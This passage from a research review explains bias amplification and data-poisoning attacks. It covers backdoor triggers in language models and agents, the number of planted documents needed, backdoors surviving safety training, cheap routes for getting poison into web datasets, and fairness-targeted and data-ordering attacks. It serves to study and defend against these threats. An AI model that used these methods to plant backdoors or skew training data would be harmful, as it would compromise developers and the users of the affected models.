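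Tuning a model for accuracy alone will miss the bottom of the V, where amplification is lowest. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width. It peaked at a weight decay of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, while amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, almost three times as high.

More training data always improved accuracy, and beyond a certain amount, it also reduced amplification. The smallest training sets produced little amplification too. Hall and colleagues suspect this is because networks trained on so few images learn chance patterns and miss the skew.

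Amplification was only weakly related to overconfidence, measured as the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. As networks grew, the two at first moved in opposite directions, and rose together only among the larger networks. Good calibration therefore does not guarantee low amplification. All these results concern two groups and yes-or-no questions about images.

### Many weak features

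Leino and colleagues found a separate effect that needs no conspicuous cue. They generated data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong feature pointing to it. There were also many weak features, noisy and only slightly informative, which all pointed to class 1. The best possible classifier gives the weak features small weights and predicts each class half the time.

Logistic regression trained by gradient descent on too few examples gave the weak features too much weight. Each of these errors is small, but they favour the same class and add up. With 1,000 weak features, the share of predictions for class 1 was 24.1 percentage points too high. The excess shrank with more training data. It was also smaller and less common when Leino and colleagues fitted the same kind of model with L-BFGS, another optimisation method, so gradient descent is part of the cause.

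Leino and colleagues found a similar excess in a deep network trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive". The labels were almost evenly split (50.4% to 49.6%), but the proportions in the network's predictions were off by 7.7 points. The researchers kept only the most influential features in the network's last layer and set the weights of the others to zero. The error in the proportions fell to 0.2 points, while accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. Unlike the amplification of the best possible classifier, this kind can be removed without reducing accuracy.

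The CelebA result supports the idea that the skew comes from weak features, but it does not show that one class had too many of them. Only 50.2% of the features pointed to the more common class, and removing features until the two classes had equal numbers left the error at 7.7 points.

Hall and colleagues found that very small training sets reduce amplification, but they measured how predictions differ between groups. Leino and colleagues measured how often a classifier predicts each class, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

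### When a network can memorise the exceptions

A training image that contradicts a cue keeps producing large corrections until the model classifies it correctly. A small model can usually do this only by learning a feature that also works for other images. A large network can instead memorise the image, using details that no other image shares. The corrections then stop, and the network has learned nothing useful about similar cases.

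Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied this on two tasks. One was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. The other was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. They gave examples from small groups more weight in the loss, so that every group counted equally, and recorded the error in the group with the worst results.

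| Task | Model | Worst group, training error | Worst group, test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | Smallest | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| Hair colour | Large | 0% | over 60% |
| Birds | Small | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Birds | Large | 0% | at least 42.4% |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both tasks, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same sign of memorisation, with networks often classifying minority groups perfectly in training but poorly in testing. When the cue was as simple as background brightness, the networks relied on it almost exclusively.

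A large network could also learn the intended feature and memorise the examples that feature gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the solution that requires the least memorising. One of their simulations has 3,000 examples, and a nearly noise-free cue contradicts the label in 10% of them, so a model that relies on the cue has to memorise about 300 examples. The intended feature is noisier and is wrong for about 16% of the examples, so a model that relies on it has to memorise about 480. The large models used the cue. When the cue contradicted the label half the time, relying on it would have meant memorising about 1,500 examples, and large models did better on the worst group than small ones.

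They proved this account for a linear model. Gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest weights, up to a scaling factor, among all those that fit the training data with a given margin, and every memorised example makes the weights larger. The proof covers an extreme case in which the cue matches the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples. A sufficiently large model then misclassifies at least two-thirds of the group it handles worst, while a small one misclassifies less than a quarter.

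The proof also shows why giving minority examples extra weight fails in large models. Once a model fits an example perfectly, the loss on that example is close to zero, and multiplying it by ten changes little. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size worked, because a model relying on the cue would then have to memorise a large share of the remaining examples.

In these experiments the smallest networks did best on the worst group, whereas Hall and colleagues found strong amplification in small networks. The weighting, which Hall and colleagues did not use, probably explains the difference. It raises the training loss of a network that relies on the cue and cannot memorise the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues trained without it, they found high error in the worst group at every model size.

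### Unequal errors in balanced data

Bell and Sagun also use simplicity bias to explain the widened accuracy gaps they found in balanced data. In their account, training fits the easier group first, to the detriment of the harder one. Across 30 artificial tasks made from CIFAR-100, their amplification factor (the same ratio of gaps as ADD) was 1.19 (± 0.12) for an 18-layer residual network and 0.84 (± 0.04) for LeNet, an older and simpler design. LeNet's lower factor is little reason to prefer it, because the simple models were inaccurate for both groups.

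Making the residual network wider reduced the factor almost to 1. The factor peaked at around 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early left it higher. Weight decay had practically no effect.

Bell and Sagun then trained a network to estimate people's age from FairFace, a collection of face photographs with annotations of perceived race. Although they equalised the groups' size and age distribution, the shared network's accuracy on faces annotated as black fell further behind another group's than separate training would predict in all but one comparison. Faces annotated as white showed no such disadvantage. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects, accuracy was worse than expected for the lowest-income households, but this evidence is weaker because the mix of objects differed between income groups.

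Inspecting the data would not have revealed which group is hard for a network to classify. Bell and Sagun tried to predict a network's accuracy on pairs of classes from the distance between the classes' average images, but that distance explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy.

Subramonian and colleagues derived such effects mathematically. In their model, each group's features follow a Gaussian distribution, and each group has its own true relationship between features and label, plus random label noise. The learner first mixes an input's d features into m new ones using fixed random weights, then fits m trainable weights to n examples by minimising

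average squared error + λ × sum of the squared trainable weights

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their main theorem gives the test error of each group in the limit where d, m and n all grow in fixed proportion. It splits the error into a systematic part and a part that comes from fitting label noise.

The theory confirms that ADD can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large and there is no misleading cue. This can happen, for example, when there are more features than examples and the model is large. ADD is highest when m is close to n, where the model can only just fit every training example and does so using extreme weights that generalise badly.

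With two equal groups, each separate model has n/2 examples, so it performs worst at m = n/2. ADD falls below 1 there, mainly because the separate models do so badly rather than because the shared model does well.

Subramonian and colleagues also varied the penalty λ, treating it as roughly 1 divided by the training time. With a strong penalty or very short training, ADD was about 1. As training went on, it rose above 1 in models with more parameters than examples and fell below 1 in models with fewer. When the numbers of parameters and examples were close, ADD first fell and then rose, so there may be a best penalty or stopping time. Finding it would require measuring both groups' errors on held-out data.

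The theory was tested on a real network using coloured digits. Colour was unrelated to the digit, but 25% of the labels for green digits were wrong, compared with 5% for red ones. As the theory predicts, a network trained on both colours had similar error on each, while separate networks for each colour had a wide gap. This confirms that shared training can reduce a disparity, but not that it can amplify one.

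The theory's predictions about training time match experiments less well. In the theory, amplification in a large model grows and then levels off, whereas Bell and Sagun saw an early peak with the same kind of measure. The difference may arise because the theory uses a linear learner and trains only its last layer of weights, so the learner cannot discover new features during training as a neural network does. The theory's best stopping time is therefore a reason to monitor the gap between groups during training, but it is not reliable enough to use as a setting.

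### Large pretrained models

Language models also seem to learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, cites evidence that their predictions follow the frequency of single words very early on, and that a part of the network specialised in pairs of adjacent words also forms early. It cautions that simple patterns may come first because they are so common in the data, not because training favours simplicity. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) claims to confirm theoretically that transformers, the design behind today's language models, have a simplicity bias. It proposes giving extra weight to text that a small model does not learn quickly.

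Large models also train on far more data, which could help them get past easy cues. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. The learner minimises the total number of bits needed to describe its rule and to encode the labels that the rule does not predict with certainty. In an invented example, a cue takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong 10% of the time, while a complex feature takes 10,000 bits and is always right. Relying on the cue adds 0.47 bits per example, so the complex feature needs fewer bits in total after about 21,000 examples. If the cue is wrong only 1% of the time, that takes about 123,000 examples, and if it is never wrong, no amount of data is enough. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks followed the predicted sequence of features, but on a partly artificial benchmark, not in large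 pretrained models.

On this account, more data helps only if it contains enough exceptions. That fits the title of *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), which audits how 194 image-and-text models perform on their worst group. The more specific findings are harder to generalise. Hall and colleagues' V-shape and the gap between their two best weight decays come from small image networks trained from scratch, and the best stopping time comes from a linear theory. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers had mainly applied measures of simplicity bias to simple models with few inputs, and proposes a new measure for larger models such as CLIP.

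Large models still rely on misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning, or further training, two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on data with a growing share of questions where a misleading cue suggests the wrong answer. Both models improved on such questions, even with kinds of cue absent from the fine-tuning data, but became less accurate on ordinary questions. This suggests that some of their original accuracy there had come from the cues.

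## Why a few malicious examples can change a model

A few hundred examples can be enough to teach a network to respond to a backdoor trigger, even when they make up a tiny fraction of the training data. An easy cue, by contrast, gains its influence by appearing in much of that data.

Suppose a dataset has a million photographs, and annotators mislabel 1% of them at random. The 10,000 errors are spread across all kinds of photographs, so for any common feature, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about 99 to 1. If nearly all the photographs with steam show cooking, a model trained on this data will be slightly less confident that steam means cooking than one trained on correct labels, but it will give the same answers.

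Suppose an adversary instead adds 250 photographs with a small green square in the corner. None of them shows cooking, but all are labeled "cooking". They make up only 0.025% of the data, but no other photograph has a green square, so nothing in the data contradicts the rule that a green square means cooking.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) also write, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, that large networks tolerate a lot of random label noise, but tiny amounts of adversarial noise can cause targeted mistakes. Random noise still does some harm. Nakkiran and Bansal's networks repeated wrong labels, but only about as often as those labels appeared in the training data.

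### A weight that clean data cannot reach

A logistic model shows why clean data offer so little protection. Add a feature, x, that is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and give it its own weight, w. The update rule is the one given earlier for the easy cue, with y (+1 or −1) as the label and q as the model's probability for the correct label:

learning rate × average over the batch of [ y × x × (1 − q) ]

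For a clean example, x is 0, so its term is zero regardless of its label or the model's error. Clean examples therefore never change the trigger weight. The planted examples all have the label +1, so each one raises the weight.

The size of the clean dataset doesn't matter either. In one pass through the data, each planted example raises w by (1 − q) × learning rate / batch size. More clean data adds batches, but these leave w unchanged, so the final w depends on the number of planted examples and not on their share of the data.

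In the table, the other features alone give the planted label a score of −5, which is a probability of 0.7%. The learning rate divided by the batch size is 0.05.

| Planted examples | Trigger weight | Probability of planted label when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 50 | 2.4 | 7% |
| 100 | 4.4 | 36% |
| 200 | 6.3 | 79% |
| 400 | 7.5 | 93% |

Changing the arbitrary step size would change the counts but not the pattern. The planted examples barely change the model's answer until the trigger weight outweighs the other features, and then the answer changes quickly. Each early example still increases the trigger weight by nearly the maximum amount, because the model is very wrong about it and 1 − q is close to 1.

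This toy model leaves out weight decay, which shrinks w even at steps with only clean data. If the penalty is (λ/2) × w² and training continues until the weights settle, the push and the pull balance:

share of planted examples × (1 − q) = λ × w

With λ = 10⁻⁵, the planted label reaches a probability of 92% if 1 example in 1,000 has the trigger, 50% if 1 in 10,000 does, and 2% if 1 in 100,000 does. So in a fully trained model with weight decay, adding clean data weakens the attack by lowering the share of examples with the trigger. A single pass through a large dataset may end well before the model reaches this balance.

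The toy model also has one weight used only for the trigger. In a real network, the weights that detect a trigger also process clean inputs, so clean examples change them and can weaken the backdoor.

In the closest published analysis, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study logistic regression and related models with weight decay, and treat the trigger as a shift of the input in some direction. A trigger of a given size has the most effect in the direction where the clean data vary least, because the clean data constrain the model little there. They prove this for squared loss and find the same pattern in experiments with logistic regression and an 18-layer residual network. The toy model is the extreme case, in which the clean data do not vary at all in the trigger's direction. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*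 (2023) had already shown that an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed in that case, although its theory assumes that the share of planted examples does not shrink towards zero.

Flynn and colleagues also found that a stronger trigger in the training data can weaken the attack. When they strengthened the training trigger but kept the test-time trigger fixed, the attack's success rose and then fell. Once the network can classify the planted examples very easily, they stop changing its weights, as in gradient starvation.

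*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single malicious example can plant a backdoor in some models. The adversary needs to know the learning method, the size of the dataset and the range of the inputs, but none of the individual examples. The planted example may have to be far more extreme than any clean one. For linear classifiers, the size that guarantees success generally grows with the amount of clean data. If the clean data don't use the planted example's direction, however, that size stays fixed, and the poisoned model treats clean inputs exactly as an unpoisoned one would. Much less extreme examples worked in the paper's experiments, but it did not study whether a data filter would catch them.

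### Why networks keep rare patterns

A network would be safer if it ignored patterns it had seen only a few times, but it would also be less accurate. Feldman explains why in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Real datasets often have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up a good part of the data. If a bird species appears in only one training photograph, the network has to rely on that photograph's label to recognise the species again.

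Feldman calls a training example's label memorised if the model predicts it after training on that example, but probably would not have without it. His theory implies that a learner must memorise such labels to get close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples also helps with new combinations of features. It is less clear how much memorisation ordinary datasets require, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, questions how far the theoretical settings apply to them.

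*SoK* (2023), another survey, reports that how strongly a network memorises an example does not show whether it is a useful rare example or a mislabelled one. A network that can memorise useful rare examples can therefore also memorise mislabelled ones, including any planted deliberately.

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a type of model can memorise while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. In their setting, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when this capacity is above zero, and a capacity of k allows k backdoors at once.

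A network also has to memorise less to learn a backdoor than to fit the same number of unrelated errors. It has to memorise unrelated exceptions, like those in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, one by one. Planted examples all share the trigger, so the network can fit them by learning one pattern, which also works on inputs it has never seen.

### From image classifiers to language models

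In 2012, Biggio and colleagues described poisoning attacks against support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Two groups, led by Gu and by Chen, introduced backdoors in 2017. Around 2020, researchers began to attack language models, starting with small ones.

A large language model usually learns in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant with a much smaller set of examples and human preferences. Because pretraining is expensive, most early attacks on large models targeted post-training. In 2023, Wan and colleagues reported that 100 planted examples could make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors they had deliberately added to a model by fine-tuning could survive later safety training.

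Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, moved the attack to pretraining. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens each. The adversary could add text amounting to 0.1% of the tokens but knew nothing about the model and had no control over post-training, which was clean. Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours in separate models:

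- writing gibberish when the trigger appears
- repeating the preceding text, which may be confidential, when the trigger appears
- complying with harmful requests when the trigger appears
- preferring one product to another, or asserting a false fact, without any trigger

All of these behaviours except compliance with harmful requests measurably survived post-training. The poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and this behaviour persisted even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned.

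These results are for a fixed share of the training data, and developers train larger models on more text. If an attacker always had to poison 0.1% of the data, they would need to plant a billion tokens in a trillion-token dataset, and training on more text would itself make attacks harder.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of malicious documents an attack needs grows with the amount of training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. For each of these eight combinations, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions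 and trained with three random seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish when they saw a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model, but the effect changed little. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, when they had seen the same number of planted documents.

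In this experiment, larger models were mostly also trained on more clean data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, but more clean data dilutes the malicious ones, so the two effects could have cancelled out and kept the number of malicious examples needed constant. The runs with half and twice the data vary the amount of data independently of model size, but only over a fourfold range.

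Souly and colleagues therefore ran further tests with the model size fixed. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted examples meant to make it switch from English to German. When these examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, success again depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. The model needed more examples to learn the switch when they were packed densely into the same batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of training steps that include planted data also matters.

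The fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of clean data more widely. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples needed. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20. The toy model also predicts a drop, but a larger one.

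The toy model implies that clean training can never weaken a backdoor, but in these experiments it did. After Pythia had learned to switch to German almost every time, training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps slowly lowered the backdoor's success rate. The speed of the decline depended on how the planted examples had been distributed, but Souly and colleagues could not identify a pattern. In the Llama experiments, enough clean fine-tuning after the planted examples brought the success rate close to zero. Weight decay and shared features therefore seem to matter over long stretches of training, even if they did little to protect models that kept receiving planted documents until the end.

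Training against the planted behaviour worked faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers. This reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero in Pythia, and about 100 examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. But these examples targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted, which a developer would not usually know.

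The number 250 is also specific to the experiment. Producing gibberish requires no competence, and it is useful to an attacker mainly for disruption. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that planted a hidden action in Qwen3-4B, a model that can use software tools. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, and near the threshold it depended on the random seed. These runs support the view that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

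No theory yet fully explains why an attack needs a nearly constant number of malicious examples. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation based on feature learning, a network's ability to adapt its features to the data. In the paper's mathematical model, compensating for a 100-fold cut in the share of malicious examples requires a trigger ten times as strong if the features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if one feature can adapt to the trigger. Small shares are therefore more dangerous than a linear analysis suggests. However, the number of examples needed is not constant in this model, because an attack with a trigger of fixed strength still weakens as the share falls.

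### Persistence through later training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, which Souly and colleagues had not tested, and used a more harmful behaviour than theirs. The models were agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and the planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker. The attacker could add documents to the pretraining data but knew nothing about the model, its later training or how people would use it.

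Hu and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. They then put each model through three stages of clean post-training. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts. It covers only the more effective of two kinds of planted text.

| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in ordinary use | Rare trigger that the attacker must supply |
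|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt may be much lower. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. Measuring success over 32 attempts is still reasonable for an agent that many people use, since an attacker may need only one success.

Without the trigger, the planted command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned models also performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks. At the largest size, after pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean ones 58.3%. Such benchmarks would not reveal the backdoor, which is one reason it is hard to detect.

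Every model was trained on the same corpus, so the rise from 13.1% to 92.7% is an effect of model size. It does not show whether a larger clean corpus would dilute the attack. The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' comparison between model sizes.

Hu and colleagues also lowered the planted share for the largest model and the rare trigger. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the agent still produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts. The exact figures are unreliable, because this result comes from a single training run and the rate at the larger share of 0.01% was only 0.8%. The 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used to produce gibberish reliably. A similar amount of planted text had a far weaker effect when the behaviour was more specific and had to survive post-training.

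Larger models do not always retain more of a planted behaviour. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over a competitor, without a trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest kept less than 15%. Their models were mostly smaller than those of Hu and colleagues, and the two studies differed in the behaviour planted and the later training. It is therefore unclear how well planted behaviours will persist in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

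### Getting planted text into the data

All of these experiments assume that the adversary's examples reach the training set. Carlini and colleagues examined how realistic that is for ten public datasets. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name lapses, someone else can buy it and change the images that later users download. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M in 2023, which is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets.

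Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. After their warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added checks that reveal whether an image has changed since they collected it. These checks don't help if the content was already malicious then.

For text, they considered edits to Wikipedia that might be copied for training before moderators reverse them. They estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. According to Souly and colleagues, that would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

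Graf and colleagues studied website comments, which cover much more of the web. They simulated the attack on stored copies of web pages instead of posting anything. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment system, 71.9% of the comments planted there survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor data. Together, these rates give an attempt on a randomly chosen page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. At that rate, 250 successes would take some 190,000 attempts, which automated posting could manage. Advertisements did not get through, because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

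The 3.4% figure makes the attack look easier than it is, because it includes every page with a recognisable comment system, although some systems require an account and moderators may delete planted comments. The comparison with 250 documents does the same, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. The lowest share of planted text that Graf and colleagues tested in their own models was 0.001%. For their largest model, that is roughly 10,000 comments of this length, which would take about 8 million attempts to plant.

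## How poisoned data can make a model unfair on purpose

An attacker can poison training data to make a model treat one group worse, without using a trigger. If the group is small, this barely changes overall accuracy, which is an average over everyone. For example, if the group makes up 5% of the people and the model's accuracy on it falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point.

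Take a bank whose model decides on 10,000 loan applications, 500 of them from a minority. In both groups, 40% of the applicants would repay. The model at first approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not. After an attack, it also refuses 100 minority applicants who would have repaid and whom it used to approve. Researchers often measure such harm against two criteria:

- Demographic parity means that the model gives a positive answer equally often in both groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group.
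- Equal opportunity means that it does so equally often among people whose correct label, Y, is positive: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

The gap is the difference between the two sides of each equation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Accuracy on the minority | 90% | 70% |
| Approval rate, majority and minority | 42% and 42% | 42% and 22% |
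| Demographic parity gap | 0 points | 20 points |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% and 90% | 90% and 40% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 points | 50 points |

The directional measure of bias amplification would miss this attack if the reference were the clean data, because group and label are independent there.

### Aiming at the gap

Making a model less accurate can leave it just as fair, because the extra errors may fall equally on both groups. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore designed an attack that chooses planted examples to widen the gap between the groups. Their white-box attacker knows the model and its training data. Their black-box attacker has only a separate sample from the same source, and tunes the planted examples on a substitute model without querying the real one.

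Both attacks widened the gap on COMPAS, the records of 6,167 offenders, and affected accuracy less. The black-box attack became erratic above about 20% planted examples, and sometimes cut accuracy enough to be easy to notice. A standard attack on accuracy affected fairness much less. Solans and colleagues tested only simple classifiers, not neural networks. Planted examples tuned on logistic regression worked about as well on support vector machines, but less well on decision trees.

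*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) found the same contrast on three datasets about credit, reoffending and drug use, with groups defined by gender. Its most effective attack strengthened the statistical link between gender and the model's decision. An attack aimed only at accuracy greatly reduced accuracy but had little effect on fairness. However, the paper assumed a strong attacker, who used the test data to choose which examples to plant and, in some tests, planted as many as there were clean examples.

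These shares are far larger than the fractions of a percent that can be enough to plant a backdoor. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, the targeted group also appears in the clean data, where correct labels work against the attack. The attack's success therefore depends on the number of planted examples relative to the group's genuine ones, so an attacker needs few to target a small group.

### Attacks on one small group

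In a subpopulation attack, the adversary tries to lower a model's accuracy on one group of inputs without affecting the rest. *Fragile Giants* (2024) explains that the attack targets a whole distribution of inputs rather than a list of known examples, so the damage has to extend to members of the group that the attacker has never seen.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea, assuming a fairly weak attacker. The attacker can only add examples and does not know the training data or the model's weights, but has a similar dataset and knows the network's design. The added examples are ordinary members of the targeted group with a wrong label. Jagielski and colleagues picked groups either by recorded attributes such as race and age, or by sorting the data into 100 clusters of examples that a network represents similarly.

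The table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, for the five clusters that lost the most. The attacker planted one example for every genuine one in the cluster.

| Task | Small model: cluster | Small model: other data | Large model: cluster | Large model: other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 32.7 | 1.4 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Gender from faces (UTKFace) | 13.2 | 0.3 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
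| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2.9 | −0.3 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

The large models were more vulnerable on all three tasks. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that large models learn more rules specific to one group, which would also explain why accuracy on the other data fell so little. In the worst case, 126 planted images raised one cluster's error rate by 74 percentage points. Those images were only 0.5% of the 25,000 training images, but they left about half of that cluster's labels wrong, so the effect was not out of proportion to the cluster's own data.

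Attacks on groups of people defined by recorded attributes were usually weaker. On census-style data about income, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. The planted records outnumbered the group's genuine ones two to one, so the network resisted the false labels more than it magnified them. But the groups in this test had at most 100 members, so the attack needed no more than about 200 records. On the face data, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%. The drop was exactly 40 points at all three attack sizes, which suggests that the test set contained only a handful of people from this group.

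The network trained on faces received only pixels, not race or age. Leaving such attributes out of the data therefore does not prevent an attack on the group.

Only the film-review test used a language model, BERT, which is tiny by current standards. When Jagielski and colleagues retrained all of BERT and planted two examples for every genuine one, the five worst clusters lost 30.3 points. In 2026, Graf and colleagues tested a pretraining attack that made models favour one company, so planted text could plausibly also create a skew between groups of people. But favouring a company differs from making more errors about a group, and those experiments don't show how long such a disparity would last.

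Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning algorithms have no automatic defence against such attacks. If the label an algorithm gives to members of a group depends only on that group's training examples, an attacker can add as many contradicting examples as there are genuine ones, and nothing in the data then distinguishes the two. The proof applies to methods such as nearest-neighbour, but only by analogy to neural networks. In their experiments, some groups were hard to attack, and accuracy never fell to zero in any group. TRIM, a filter that discards examples with a high training loss, eliminated a 48-point drop in accuracy for one group of faces but left a 24-point drop for another almost unchanged. The proof also assumes that no human intervenes. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a carefully annotated validation set could expose an attack, if its makers know which groups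 to check.

### Changing only the order

Gradient descent normally takes its training examples in random order, and an attacker who controls the order may not need false data. For example, a very simple learner could estimate how often a group repays its loans by starting at 50% and moving 5% of the way towards 100% after each repayment and towards 0% after each default. With 50 repayments and 50 defaults in random order, its estimate ends up around 50%. If all the defaults come first, it ends at 93%, and if all the repayments come first, it ends at 7%. Someone who arranged the order for only one group could therefore create a gap between the estimates for that group and the others, even with balanced data.

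Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) tested such attacks on neural networks in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. To a first approximation, one pass through the data moves the weights by the sum of all the batches' updates, which is the same in any order. But each update changes the weights from which the next one starts. This adds an order-dependent correction proportional to the square of the learning rate.

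Reordering whole batches reduced test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, while training accuracy stayed above 99%. It had almost no effect on a text task, sorting news articles by topic. Redistributing the images among batches reduced image classifiers to guessing.

Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors using only genuine images with correct labels. They picked batches whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of a poisoned batch. With white-box access and the more effective of two triggers, the attack success rate reached 91% (± 13). With the other trigger, it was at most 34%. Besides changing the order of the images, this attack controls which ones the network sees and how often.

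None of these experiments measured a gap between groups, which Shumailov and colleagues left to future work. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of a credit-scoring model whose training begins with ten rich men and ten poor women and which stays sexist although the full dataset is representative. The example depends on early training having a lasting effect, whereas in the simple learner above, the earliest examples matter least. Networks do sometimes show such an effect. In one test by Shumailov and colleagues, accuracy was still 3 points lower 90 passes after a single manipulated pass through the data.

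Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the attack. The attacker has to control the software or hardware that delivers the data during training, so Shumailov and colleagues recommend, as a defence, that developers be able to show where the random order of the data came from.

### How unfair an attacker can make any learner

Experiments test particular attacks on particular models. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, instead asked what an attacker can do to any learning method, including those designed to be fair. In their version of malicious noise, the attacker gains control of each training example with probability α. The attacker can replace the controlled examples with anything, and knows the learning method, the true population and the rest of the data.

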